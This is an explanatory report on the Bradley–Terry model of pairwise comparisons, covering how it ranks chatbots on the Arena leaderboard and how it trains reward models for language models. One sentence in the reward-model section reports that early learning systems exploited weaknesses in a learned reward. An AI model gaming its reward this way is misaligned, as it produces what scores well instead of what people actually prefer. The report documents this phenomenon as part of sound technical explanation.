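# The Bradley–Terry model in chatbot rankings and reward models

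## One formula with two uses

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model of contests between two competitors. It gives each competitor one hidden number, its strength, and the chance that one beats the other depends only on the difference between their strengths. Any comparison that yields a winner can count as a contest. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists applications to chess, college sports, wine tasting, animal behaviour and the ranking of universities.

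Public leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model to rank chatbots from people's votes between pairs of answers. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, also use it to train reward models, which are networks that score individual answers. Those scores then guide the chatbot's training.

### Comparing instead of grading

In both uses, the data come from people who read two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Marks out of ten would be harder to compare because different people use different scales. A generous grader's seven may be a strict grader's five. When a generous grader compares two answers, the generosity applies to both and largely cancels out.

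Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked users to vote instead of score because they could not easily set one grading rubric for so many people. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had faced the same choice in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, when they asked contractors to judge one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. In some domains, people found comparisons easier than numerical scores, and the comparisons were equally useful for learning what people preferred. The average judgement took three to five seconds.

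The drawback of a choice is that it does not show how strongly the voter preferred one answer to the other. A voter who barely prefers an answer and a voter who finds the other one useless leave the same record. Inferring the margin requires many choices and a formula that links win rates to strengths.

The best-known source of such choices is the website that Chiang and colleagues describe. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley, was later renamed LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. A visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two anonymous language models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and only votes cast before then count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on its text leaderboard on 22 November.

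### The formula

Let γA be the worth of competitor A, a positive number, and γB the worth of competitor B. The Bradley–Terry model sets

P(A beats B) = γA / (γA + γB).

If A has a worth of 3 and B has a worth of 1, A wins three contests in four. The odds are the same as in a raffle where A holds three tickets and B holds one.

The same statement is shorter in odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 75% chance means odds of three to one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A beating B are γA/γB, so odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at three to one and B beats C at two to one, the model gives A odds of six to one against C, or a win about 86% of the time, even if A and C have never met. Hamilton and colleagues credit the statistician I. J. Good with a 1955 argument for the converse, that anyone who accepts this multiplication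 rule arrives at the Bradley–Terry formula.

Sums are easier to handle than products, so statisticians usually work with logarithms. The strength of A, written θA, is the natural logarithm of its worth. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, of A beating B is then θA − θB. Getting back from log-odds to a probability takes one step. Dividing the top and bottom of the first formula by γA gives 1/(1 + γB/γA), and since γB/γA equals e^−(θA − θB),

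P(A beats B) = σ(θA − θB), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any real number into a probability. Equal strengths give σ(0) = 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%, so each extra unit adds less to the favourite's win rate. Near zero the curve is almost straight, with a slope of one quarter, so a lead of 0.04 adds about one percentage point. In the raffle example the log-odds are ln 3, about 1.10, and σ(1.10) is again 75%.

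The formula uses only differences between strengths, so adding the same constant to every strength changes no prediction. Names for the two quantities vary between fields. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses "strength" for what this report calls the worth and "utility" for its logarithm, and machine-learning papers often use "reward" or "score".

Fang and colleagues point out that n competitors form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each of which could in principle have its own win rate, while the Bradley–Terry model has only n − 1 free parameters. For Arena's 427 models, that means 426 parameters instead of 90,951 win rates. A leaderboard can therefore predict the result for two models that no voter has compared. However, no set of strengths can describe some patterns, such as rock–paper–scissors, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats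 A.

### The points scale

Chatbot leaderboards report strengths in the units of chess ratings, in which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If A is d points ahead of B, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Arena says it multiplies the fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000, "a purely cosmetic transformation" that puts them in the range of chess ratings. Multiplying by 400 produces the chess scale when the coefficients are base-10 logarithms. Since θ uses natural logarithms, one unit of θ equals about 174 points on that scale (400 divided by ln 10).

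| Lead in points | Odds for the leader | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.01 to 1 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% |
| 30 | 1.19 to 1 | 54.3% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

Scores at the top of a chatbot leaderboard are close together. On Arena's list of 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon stood first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. The 7-point lead predicts that voters prefer Carbon 51% of the time. Even against the model in fifteenth place, which had 1,493 points, Carbon's expected win rate is only 55%. Contests become lopsided only when the gap is much larger. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, would still win about 22 of every 100 votes against Carbon.

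According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a Chinese technology site, Claude Fable 5 led Arena's text ranking in early September with 1,507 points, two ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. A true lead of that size would mean about six more wins than losses in every thousand votes between the two models. The margins of error were ±5 points for the first model (27,189 votes) and ±4 for the second (72,099 votes), and the bulletin advises readers to treat gaps within the margin as ties.

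### From chess to language models

The idea of recovering a scale from comparisons goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who in 1927 wanted to measure things that can't be measured directly, such as how strongly a statement expresses an attitude. Thurstone supposed that each item produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the judge picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve, the win rate follows the normal distribution. If they follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a slightly different shape, the win rate follows the logistic function. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice.

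The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the logistic version in 1929 to score chess tournaments, calling the worths *Spielstärken* ("playing strengths"). The paper had little influence, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the formula in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it from the general axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. Some authors therefore call it the Bradley–Terry–Luce model.

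Arpad Elo's rating system brought the same curve back to chess. It adjusts a player's points after each game by comparing the result with the predicted one. Both modern applications draw on Elo's system. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a deep network to human comparisons, and explained their reward scale by analogy with Elo points. Chatbot Arena launched in 2023 with Elo ratings, but that December its organisers, the research collective LMSYS, switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that Elo's updates put more weight on recent games, which suits chess because players' form changes, whereas most language models stay the same after release.

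### Rating models and rating answers

On Arena, the competitors are the language models. A single answer is like one game, and each model is rated on its record over many games. The output is one number per model.

In a reward model, the competitors are answers. Developers want such scores because reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, requires judging a very large number of attempts. Christiano and colleagues judged it too expensive to have people do this directly, since their systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They trained a network to predict people's choices and used it to supply the rewards, so that people had to judge less than 1% of the system's interactions.

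For language models the procedure starts from preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the preferred one. A network r reads a prompt x together with an answer y and puts out one number, r(x, y). The probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

This is the earlier formula with r in place of θ. In both applications, the computer looks for the numbers that make the recorded choices most probable, which is a form of logistic regression. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes the training of a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences.

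Chatbot rankings have far more comparisons per competitor than reward-model datasets do, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) show in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. By their figures, Arena had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, so N answers give N/2 results. Estimating N separate strengths from randomly chosen pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

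Suppose two answers are compared once with each other and never with any other answer in the dataset. Any strength for the winner above the loser's is compatible with that result, and the higher it is, the better the model fits. We also can't tell from this result how either answer compares with the rest of the dataset.

A reward model gets round this by computing each answer's strength from its text instead of fitting a separate strength for each one, so evidence about one answer bears on every answer that resembles it. Sun and colleagues point to a precedent from 1973, when the statistician A. Springall made strength a weighted sum of measured features, and to sports analysts, who rate a new team from its line-up before it has played. A reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network and can score answers that nobody has judged, which training requires. Arena's method, by contrast,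 cannot score a new language model until people have voted on it.

An Arena score summarises thousands of votes on a model, and more votes make it more precise. A reward model predicts the score of a new answer, and its accuracy depends on how well the network has generalised from the answers it was trained on.

A win rate also means something different in each case. When Arena's scores imply that one model beats another 60% of the time, that figure is an average over voters, prompts and the answers the two models happened to produce. In a preference pair, the prompt and both answers are fixed. In the interpretation Sun and colleagues describe, the remaining randomness comes from the choice of annotator, so a 60% win rate for one answer means that six out of ten annotators would pick it.

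Arena's scores can be compared across all its models because chains of contests connect them, but rewards learned from same-prompt pairs can be compared only within a prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. So if a poem gets a reward of 3 and a piece of code written for a different prompt gets 2, that does not mean people would prefer the poem.

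Finally, errors have different effects in the two uses, because people read a leaderboard while a training algorithm maximises a reward. If Arena's score for a model is ten points too high, readers may put two nearly equal models in the wrong order. If a reward model overrates some kind of answer, training pushes the language model to produce more of it. In their first experiments with games and robots, Christiano and colleagues had to keep collecting new comparisons during training to stop the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

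## What a strength means and how it is estimated

There are two ways to derive the Bradley–Terry formula, one from a rule about odds and the other from noise in people's judgements. As an example for both, suppose A has beaten B 6–3, B has beaten C 6–3, and A has beaten C 8–2.

### A rule about odds

A's record against B gives odds of two to one, and so does B's record against C. The product is four to one, which in this example is also A's record against C. I. J. Good's 1955 argument turns this multiplication into a rule. If O(A, B) stands for the odds of A beating B, then for any three competitors

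O(A, B) × O(B, C) = O(A, C).

To get from the rule to the formula, pick any competitor R as a reference and define everyone's worth as their odds of beating R, so that γA = O(A, R). R's odds against B are the inverse of B's odds against R, or 1/γB. Going from A to B by way of R then gives

O(A, B) = O(A, R) × O(R, B) = γA/γB,

and odds of γA to γB are the same thing as a probability of γA/(γA + γB). With C as the reference, the three worths in the example are 4, 2 and 1.

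Odds do not have to multiply, so the rule needs some defence. It seems reasonable to expect some consistency between pairs, so that if B finds C easier to beat than D, A does too. Hamilton and colleagues call multiplying the odds perhaps the simplest way to guarantee this. They also describe a 1983 argument by Thomas Jech about competitors who never meet. Suppose A and C each play B once. If A beats B and B beats C, count that as a win for A over C. If both results go the other way, count it as a win for C. Otherwise, count it for neither. The chance of a win for A, divided by the chance of a win for C, is then the odds that A beats B multiplied by the odds that B beats C. Jech concluded that this was the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold".

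The rule that odds multiply implies that the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is as probable as the reverse cycle. In the example, the first has a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5 and the second has a probability of 4/5 × 1/3 × 1/3, both of which equal 4/45. The rule is a testable assumption, because anyone with enough results for three competitors can check whether the two products match.

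### Noisy impressions

The second derivation starts from Thurstone's idea that impressions fluctuate. The impression A makes is θA + εA, where θA is its typical value and εA is random noise. The impression B makes is likewise θB + εB.

Now let the noise follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side. With γ = e^θ, the chance that B's impression falls below some level x is exp(−γB e^−x). The probability density of A's impression at x is γA e^−x exp(−γA e^−x). A wins when B's impression falls below A's, so we multiply the two expressions and add up over every level x:

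P(A beats B) = ∫ γA e^−x exp(−(γA + γB) e^−x) dx = γA/(γA + γB).

The integral equals γA/(γA + γB) because the expression inside it is that fraction times the density of a Gumbel impression with worth γA + γB, and every density integrates to 1.

Hamilton and colleagues report a rationale for Gumbel noise that Thompson and Singh published in 1967. Suppose an impression comes from many small stimuli. If the judge responds to their average, the noise tends to the normal distribution, as in Thurstone's own model. If the judge responds to the strongest of them, the noise tends to the Gumbel distribution for many common kinds of stimulus. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models also arise from a game in which two teams score at random moments at constant rates. If the first team to score wins, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chances of winning exactly, with the scoring rates as worths. If the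 winner is the first to reach some large number of points, the chances approach those of Thurstone's model.

Nobody knows whether a person reading two chatbot answers responds to an average or to a maximum, but it usually makes little difference to the predictions. If A beats B two times in three and B beats C two times in three, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 80.0% of the time, and Thurstone's model predicts 80.5%. It would take tens of thousands of votes to tell these apart. The predictions differ substantially only in lopsided contests. If A beats B at ten to one and B beats C at the same odds, the Bradley–Terry model gives A odds of 100 to one against C, while Thurstone's gives about 260 to one.

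Strength is also measured in units of the noise. If every strength and the noise both doubled, all the win rates would stay the same, so win rates determine strengths only relative to the noise. The standard formula therefore fixes the size of the noise. A large gap between two chatbots means that voters prefer one very consistently, but the difference in quality might still be small if nearly every voter notices it and cares about it in the same way.

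### Strengths are relative to a pool

Adding a constant to every strength multiplies every worth by the same number and changes no prediction, so worths of 4, 2 and 1 are the same estimate as worths of 400, 200 and 100. Data cannot determine which constant to use, because every choice makes the observed results equally probable. Statisticians therefore say that the strengths are not identifiable without a further condition.

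Reporting strengths as specific numbers requires a convention, such as making them sum to zero or fixing one competitor's strength at zero. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, makes the worths sum to 1, which turns 4:2:1 into 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, sets the geometric mean of the worths to 1, which is equivalent to making the strengths sum to zero. The worths in the example then become 2, 1 and 0.5. Each is the odds of beating an average competitor, one whose strength equals the mean of the pool, so A has odds of two to one against that competitor and C has odds of one to two.

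Under this convention, a competitor's number can change when the pool changes. Suppose D joins the example with four times A's worth. The average rises, and A drops from 120 points above it to 30 points above it. A is no weaker, since its odds against B and C are still two to one and four to one. Fixing one competitor's strength avoids this shift, but then all the other numbers are distances from that competitor.

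For the same reason, raw scores from separate leaderboards cannot be compared. If two groups of models have each competed only among themselves, adding the same amount to every strength in one group changes no prediction about a pair that has met. Fang and colleagues explain that a convention makes the strengths identifiable only if the comparison graph is connected, meaning that a chain of contests joins every competitor to every other.

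### Fitting strengths to results

The method of maximum likelihood picks the worths that make the recorded results most probable. If the contests are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the individual results. A's six wins over B contribute (γA/(γA + γB))⁶, B's three wins over A contribute (γB/(γA + γB))³, and the other pairs contribute in the same way. Collecting the factors gives the likelihood of the example:

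L = γA¹⁴ γB⁹ γC⁵ / [(γA + γB)⁹ (γB + γC)⁹ (γA + γC)¹⁰].

The exponents on the top line are each competitor's total wins (14 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C). The exponents on the bottom line are the number of contests between each pair. Nothing else from the results appears in the formula, so once we know the schedule, the win totals contain all the information in the results about the strengths. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

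Because of this property, different sets of results can produce the same estimate. Suppose the schedule is the same, but B beat A 5–4, C beat B 5–4, and A beat C 10–0. A still has 14 wins, B has 9 and C has 5, so the estimate is again 4:2:1. The fit puts A 120 points above B even though B won more of the contests between them. The maximum value of the likelihood is also unchanged, so the misfit can be found only by comparing the predicted and actual results pair by pair.

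According to Hamilton and colleagues, Bühlmann and Huber proved in 1963 that Bradley–Terry is the only model of independent comparisons in which win totals are sufficient, meaning that they contain all the information the results give about the teams' strengths. That gives sports leagues a reason to use it, because they already rank teams by wins in a round-robin, where everyone plays everyone equally often. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same order in a round-robin and extends the principle to schedules in which some teams have harder opponents.

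Hamilton and colleagues illustrate the extension with three teams, F, G and H, whose worths are also 4:2:1. In the first tournament, each pair meets 15 times, and G wins 15 of its 30 matches. In the second, H plays six times as many matches against each of the others, and every pair's win rate stays the same. G now wins 65 of its 105 matches. Its overall win rate rises from 50% to 62% only because it plays H, the weakest team, more often. The Bradley–Terry estimate is 4:2:1 in both tournaments. Basic PageRank, the method behind Google's original search ranking, puts H first in the second tournament because it counts H's many wins without allowing for its many losses.

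To find the maximum in general, let Wi be competitor i's total wins and nij the number of contests between i and j. The logarithm of the likelihood is

ln L = Σi Wi θi − Σi<j nij ln(γi + γj),

where the second sum runs over pairs. At the maximum, a tiny change in any one strength has no effect on ln L, so its derivative with respect to each θi is zero. The first sum contributes Wi to that derivative. Each term in the second sum that involves i contributes −nij γi/(γi + γj), which is minus the number of contests times i's chance of winning each one. Setting the total to zero gives

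Wi = Σj nij γi/(γi + γj).

The left side is the number of contests that i won, and the right side is i's expected number of wins under the model against the opponents it met. Maximum likelihood makes the two equal for every competitor. With worths of 4:2:1, A is expected to win two thirds of 9 contests against B and four fifths of 10 against C, which makes 6 + 8 = 14. B is expected to win 3 + 6 = 9, and C is expected to win 2 + 3 = 5. The recorded results are about 19 times as probable under these worths as under equal worths.

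Hamilton and colleagues argue that a team's expected wins need not equal its actual wins, because luck can bias a finite record. They are answering the concern that fairness requires the two to match, since it seems strange to tell a team, purely from its results, that it should have won more often than it did. If a competitor has a short, lucky run of wins, an estimate that matches its record exactly also reproduces the luck. Some of the corrections for undefeated competitors deliberately give up the exact match for this reason.

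Information theory offers another justification for the model. Many sets of pairwise win rates would reproduce the competitors' win totals. Of these, the Bradley–Terry rates have the greatest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so in that sense they assume the least beyond the totals. Hamilton and colleagues credit this result to Henery (1986) and Joe (1988).

Analysts can fit the model with any software for logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Logistic regression models the log-odds of a "yes" as a weighted sum of input columns and estimates the weights. Each contest is a row of data, and each competitor has a column. The row for a contest between A and B has 1 in A's column, −1 in B's and 0 in all the others. The outcome is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. The weighted sum is then θA − θB, which is the log-odds in the Bradley–Terry model, so the weights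 are the strengths. The model has no constant term. Adding one would give an advantage to whichever competitor is coded 1, which is how analysts model home advantage in sport.

### Zermelo's iteration

The wins equations have no general solution in closed form, because each competitor's worth depends on all the others. Zermelo's 1929 paper solved them by repeated approximation. Taking γi out of the sum and dividing gives the update

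γi ← Wi / Σj [nij/(γi + γj)].

The method starts with any positive worths, puts them into the right side, and uses the results as the next guess. The denominator is a count of i's contests, weighted so that those against stronger opponents count less. Two competitors with equal worths and equal wins therefore get different updates if one had a harder schedule.

In the example, all three worths start at 1. A's denominator is 9/2 + 10/2 = 9.5, so A's new worth is 14/9.5 = 1.47. B's new worth is 9/9 = 1.00, and C's is 5/9.5 = 0.53. Each later round uses the values from the round before. The estimates, scaled so that C's worth is 1, change as follows:

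| Round | Worths of A, B and C | A's lead over B, in points | B's lead over C, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 : 1 : 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.80 : 1.90 : 1 | 67 | 112 |
| 2 | 3.53 : 2.06 : 1 | 94 | 125 |
| 3 | 3.78 : 2.04 : 1 | 107 | 123 |
| 5 | 3.94 : 2.01 : 1 | 117 | 121 |
| Limit | 4 : 2 : 1 | 120 | 120 |

After the second round, each further round roughly halves the remaining error in A's worth relative to C's.

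Hunter explains why the procedure never makes the fit worse. At each step, one can construct a simpler function that equals the log-likelihood at the current guess and never exceeds it elsewhere. The competitors' worths do not interact in this function, so one can maximise it for each competitor separately, which gives exactly Zermelo's update. The update raises the simpler function, and since the log-likelihood is never below that function, it rises too. Written in terms of strengths, the log-likelihood has at most one peak, so if a peak exists, the procedure reaches it from any starting point.

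It can take a long time to get there. Newman generated 50,000 games among 1,000 artificial players and counted the rounds each method needed to settle every player's chance of beating the average player to within one in a million. Zermelo's update needed 1,270 rounds on average. Newman rearranged the same wins equations into a different update,

γi ← Σj [wij γj/(γi + γj)] / Σj [wji/(γi + γj)],

where wij is the number of times i has beaten j, and this version needed 12 rounds. The advantage was smaller on real data. For 247,531 judgements of which of two photographed people looked older, the counts were 911 and 22, and for plays in American football they were 49 and 15. In the three-competitor example, two rounds of Newman's update get to 4.05 : 1.98 : 1, about as close as five rounds of Zermelo's.

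Newman's method updates one competitor at a time and uses each new value immediately. In a 2026 analysis, Fang and colleagues found that its speed depends on updating this way. Updating everyone at once can make the method diverge when the comparison graph is nearly bipartite, meaning that the competitors fall into two groups and almost all contests are between the groups. Zermelo's method is less sensitive to whether competitors are updated one at a time or all at once. Whenever both methods converge, they give the same strengths, so choosing between them affects computing time but not the ranking.

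### Competitors that never lose

If A instead wins all 19 of its contests, 9 against B and 10 against C, the wins equation requires A to have 19 expected wins from 19 contests, which means a win probability of exactly 1 each time. No finite strength gives that probability. Raising A's strength always improves the fit, so the estimate grows without limit. A new chatbot that won all of its first dozen votes would have the same problem.

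The likelihood can lack a maximum even when no competitor is undefeated. Hunter explains the general case by dividing the competitors into two groups. If the groups have never faced each other, there is no basis for comparing them. If one group has won every contest between them, doubling the worth of everyone in that group makes each of those results more probable and leaves the chances within each group unchanged. Each further doubling raises the likelihood again, so it has no maximum. This can happen even if every member of the winning group has lost to another member of it.

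The mathematician Lester Ford gave the condition that excludes both cases in 1957. For every way of dividing the competitors into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Equivalently, if an arrow is drawn from the winner to the loser of every contest, it must be possible to follow arrows from any competitor to any other. When the condition holds, finite estimates exist and are unique up to the usual shift. The original example meets the condition because C, the weakest competitor, has beaten both of the others. Zermelo had worked on the problem before Ford, and Glickman (2013) says in *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)* that the first half of Zermelo's paper splits tournaments into groups of players to establish when the likelihood can be maximised.

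Ford's condition is stricter than requiring a connected comparison graph, because it depends on who won as well as on who met whom. An organiser can guarantee a connected graph by choosing the schedule, but can only make Ford's condition likely to hold by scheduling enough contests between competitors of similar strength.

One response is to remove the competitors that cause the trouble before fitting the model. Newman did this with 3 of the 66 animals in a record of dominance contests among wild vervet monkeys. Doing the same on a leaderboard would be awkward, because readers may most want to know about a chatbot that hasn't lost yet.

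The alternative is regularisation, which changes the fitting rule so that extreme strengths carry a cost. Newman starts from the assumption that, before any results come in, a competitor's chance of beating the average competitor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In terms of the worth γ, this amounts to multiplying the likelihood by

γ/(1 + γ)² = [γ/(γ + 1)] × [1/(γ + 1)].

The first factor on the right is the chance of beating an average competitor, and the second is the chance of losing to one. The assumption therefore has the same effect as adding a fictitious win and a fictitious loss against an average opponent to each competitor's record. Every competitor has then both beaten and lost to the same opponent, so Ford's condition always holds. Because the average opponent's worth is fixed at 1, the fictitious contests also determine the arbitrary constant. Ridge regularisation,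 which Fang and colleagues mention as another option, subtracts a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared strengths and also keeps the estimates finite.

With the fictitious contests, the undefeated A gets odds of about 17 to one against B, a lead of roughly 490 points. This estimate depends heavily on the regularisation. Counting each fictitious contest as half would raise the odds to more than 30 to one. The 19 wins show that A is much stronger than B and C, but they set no upper limit on how much stronger, so the limit has to come from the fictitious contests.

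The same correction slightly distorts estimates that were already finite. In the original example, it shrinks the gaps from 120 points to 110. Adding two fictitious contests noticeably changes the estimates for competitors with 18 or 19 real contests, but has almost no effect on a chatbot with tens of thousands of votes.

### Elo updates and batch fits

All these methods use the complete record at once, which makes them batch methods. Elo's system instead adjusts ratings after every game. When A plays B, the update is

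A's rating ← A's rating + K(S − p),

where S is 1 if A wins and 0 if A loses, and p is the chance of winning that the ratings implied before the game. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. The constant K sets the size of the step, and 32 points is a common choice. A win that the ratings made likely moves them only slightly, and an upset moves them a lot.

The derivative of a single game's log-likelihood with respect to A's strength is S − p, so each Elo update is a small step that raises the likelihood of the latest game. Olesker-Taylor (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, describes Elo as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size and shows that it learns the Bradley–Terry strengths at a rate competitive with the best known methods. Adding S − p over all of A's games gives A's actual wins minus its expected wins, and a batch maximum-likelihood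 fit makes that total zero.

The connection holds for the logistic version of Elo, which almost everyone uses today. Elo's original system used the normal curve, and *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) shows that its update is not the corresponding step for Thurstone's model. The correct step would include an extra factor that varies with the gap between the players' ratings.

Because each step starts from the ratings left by the previous one, the result depends on the order of the games. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings, K = 32, and only their nine games against each other are counted. A finishes 29 points ahead if it wins six games and then loses three, but 104 points ahead if it loses three and then wins six. The batch estimate is 120 points in either case, because the likelihood is a product and doesn't depend on the order of its factors.

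A smaller K reduces the effect of the most recent games, but the ratings then take longer to move from their starting values. Elo's update takes little compute and needs no stored history. However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the batch fit whenever the full record is available, as it has been for Arena's rankings since the 2023 switch.

*Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) argues that the Bradley–Terry and Elo methods are so closely related that they should share the name "Bradley–Terry–Élő models". Given the same strengths, they make the same predictions, but people estimate the strengths differently and use them for different purposes. Historically, statisticians used Bradley–Terry fits to rank competitors, while users of Elo wanted quick updates and forecasts.

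In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on two datasets of votes about language models. One, from Chatbot Arena, had 244,978 contests between 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 contests per model. The other, SLAM, had 2,858 contests spread almost evenly over 11 models. Elo's predictions varied markedly with K, especially on the smaller dataset. A common remedy for the order effect is to shuffle the games many times and combine the resulting ratings, but the rankings were still unstable after more than 1,000 shuffles. Daynauth and colleagues recommend against using Elo to rank language models.

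However, Elo did as well as or better than the Bradley–Terry fit when Daynauth and colleagues estimated strengths from three quarters of each dataset and predicted the rest. On the Arena data, Elo's F1 score (a measure of predictive accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.90, against 0.82 for the Bradley–Terry fit. On SLAM, both methods scored 0.87. They attribute the difference to Arena's uneven schedule, and suggest that the Bradley–Terry fit overestimates models with very lopsided records, such as gpt-4-turbo, with 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses.

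That explanation is hard to reconcile with the wins equation. In a batch fit without regularisation, gpt-4-turbo's expected wins across all the training contests equal its actual wins, so the fit can't overstate its overall record in those contests. It can overstate the model's chances against some opponents and understate them against others, and the F1 score, which Daynauth and colleagues calculated pairing by pairing, would count both as errors. We would expect such errors if one strength per model is too simple to describe the votes, but they don't explain why Elo, which also has one strength per model, predicted the Arena votes better.

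## How Arena turns votes into a leaderboard

Arena computes its scores with a batch maximum-likelihood fit. The scores differ from plain Bradley–Terry strengths because Arena discards some votes before the fit, weights the rest unequally, and adds terms to the model for answer length, formatting and other features that sway voters.

### From a prompt to a counted vote

Arena draws two models to answer each prompt and calls the contest a battle. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least one of the two to be publicly available, and at least 20% of battles to involve only public models. In other battles, one model can be an unreleased one that its developer is testing under a code name. Public models are usually equally likely to be drawn, though Arena adjusts the chances. After each vote, Arena draws a new pair, even if the user stays in the same chat. Votes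 in Side by Side mode, where users choose the models and know their names, don't count toward the leaderboard.

Since March 2026, some battles have started in Arena's direct chat, where a user normally talks to one chosen model and doesn't vote. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it turns 10% of those sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models, and the votes have counted since 12 May. The prompts come with an earlier conversation attached and tend to be longer and harder, with more coding. Since a model's score is an average over prompts, adding these votes slightly changes what the score measures.

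Arena then filters out some votes. The filter for repeated prompts, which Arena strengthened in July 2025, keeps only a limited number of votes on the most frequent prompts and removes about 10% of all votes. Another filter uses a language model to detect prompts meant to make a chatbot reveal its identity, such as "What is your name?", and affects less than 4% of votes. In September 2025 Arena also began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, because it considers their votes arbitrary. A new data pipeline in January 2026 applied the filters more consistently, with little effect on the rankings.

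### The fit and the scale

A vote that passes the filters becomes one row in a logistic regression. The code is Arena-Rank, an open-source package that LMArena released in December 2025 to replace FastChat, its older and by then unmaintained code. The fit looks for the strengths θ and coefficients β that maximise

Σt wt [yt ln pt + (1 − yt) ln(1 − pt)], where pt = σ(θA − θB + β·zt).

Here t indexes the votes, and yt is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. The weight wt sets how much the vote counts. The list zt contains the covariates, measured features of the comparison such as the difference in length, and β·zt is their weighted sum. If every weight is 1 and there are no covariates, this is the log-likelihood of the plain Bradley–Terry model.

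Before December 2023, Arena instead updated Elo scores after each vote. A copy of the early FastChat code on Hugging Face starts every model at 1,000 points and sets K to 4, so a vote for one of two equally rated models raised its score by 2 points, lowered the other's by 2, and left the rest unchanged. In the batch fit, one new vote can slightly change every score, because chains of battles connect the models. For the same reason, battles against retired models still provide information about the remaining ones, so Arena keeps them in the fit.

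Arena then converts the strengths to points. A leaderboard can anchor the scale by giving a reference model a fixed score. FastChat, for example, fixed Mixtral 8x7B Instruct at 1,114 points. The sample code in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* specifies no reference model, and on a public set of votes it gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,124 points. That score can't be compared with those on the live leaderboard, because they come from separate fits.

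A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before Arena lists it. Since July 2026, Arena has also offered AutoEval scores, which give a calibrated estimate while human votes accumulate. If the votes were cast before a model's public release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena shows a confidence interval and a rank spread, the range of ranks the model could hold, beside each score.

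### Weights for rare pairs

New models have fewer votes than old ones, and retired models stop collecting them. Since July 2025 Arena has weighted battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear. If the weight of every vote between i and j is 1/nij, where nij is the number of battles between them, the wins equation from the plain fit becomes

Σj sij = Σj σ(θi − θj),

where sij is i's observed win rate against j and both sums run over the opponents i has met. Each opponent then counts equally, whether it met i ten times or ten thousand.

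As votes accumulated, the weighted and unweighted fits would approach the same strengths if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, but they can disagree permanently if it is wrong. Suppose A beats B in 60% of 1,000 battles, B beats C in 60% of another 1,000, and A and C split their only ten battles evenly. No set of strengths fits all three results. The unweighted fit mostly follows the two pairs with 1,000 battles each and puts A 138 points ahead of C. The weighted fit counts all three pairs equally and puts A only 47 points ahead.

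The drawback is that a few votes can now move the scores a long way. If A had won seven of the ten battles against C, its lead would be 141 points in the unweighted fit, almost the same as before, but 145 points in the weighted one. Each vote in the small pair counts a hundred times as much as a vote in either large pair. Arena acknowledges that weighting raises the scores' variance and reported wider confidence intervals after the change.

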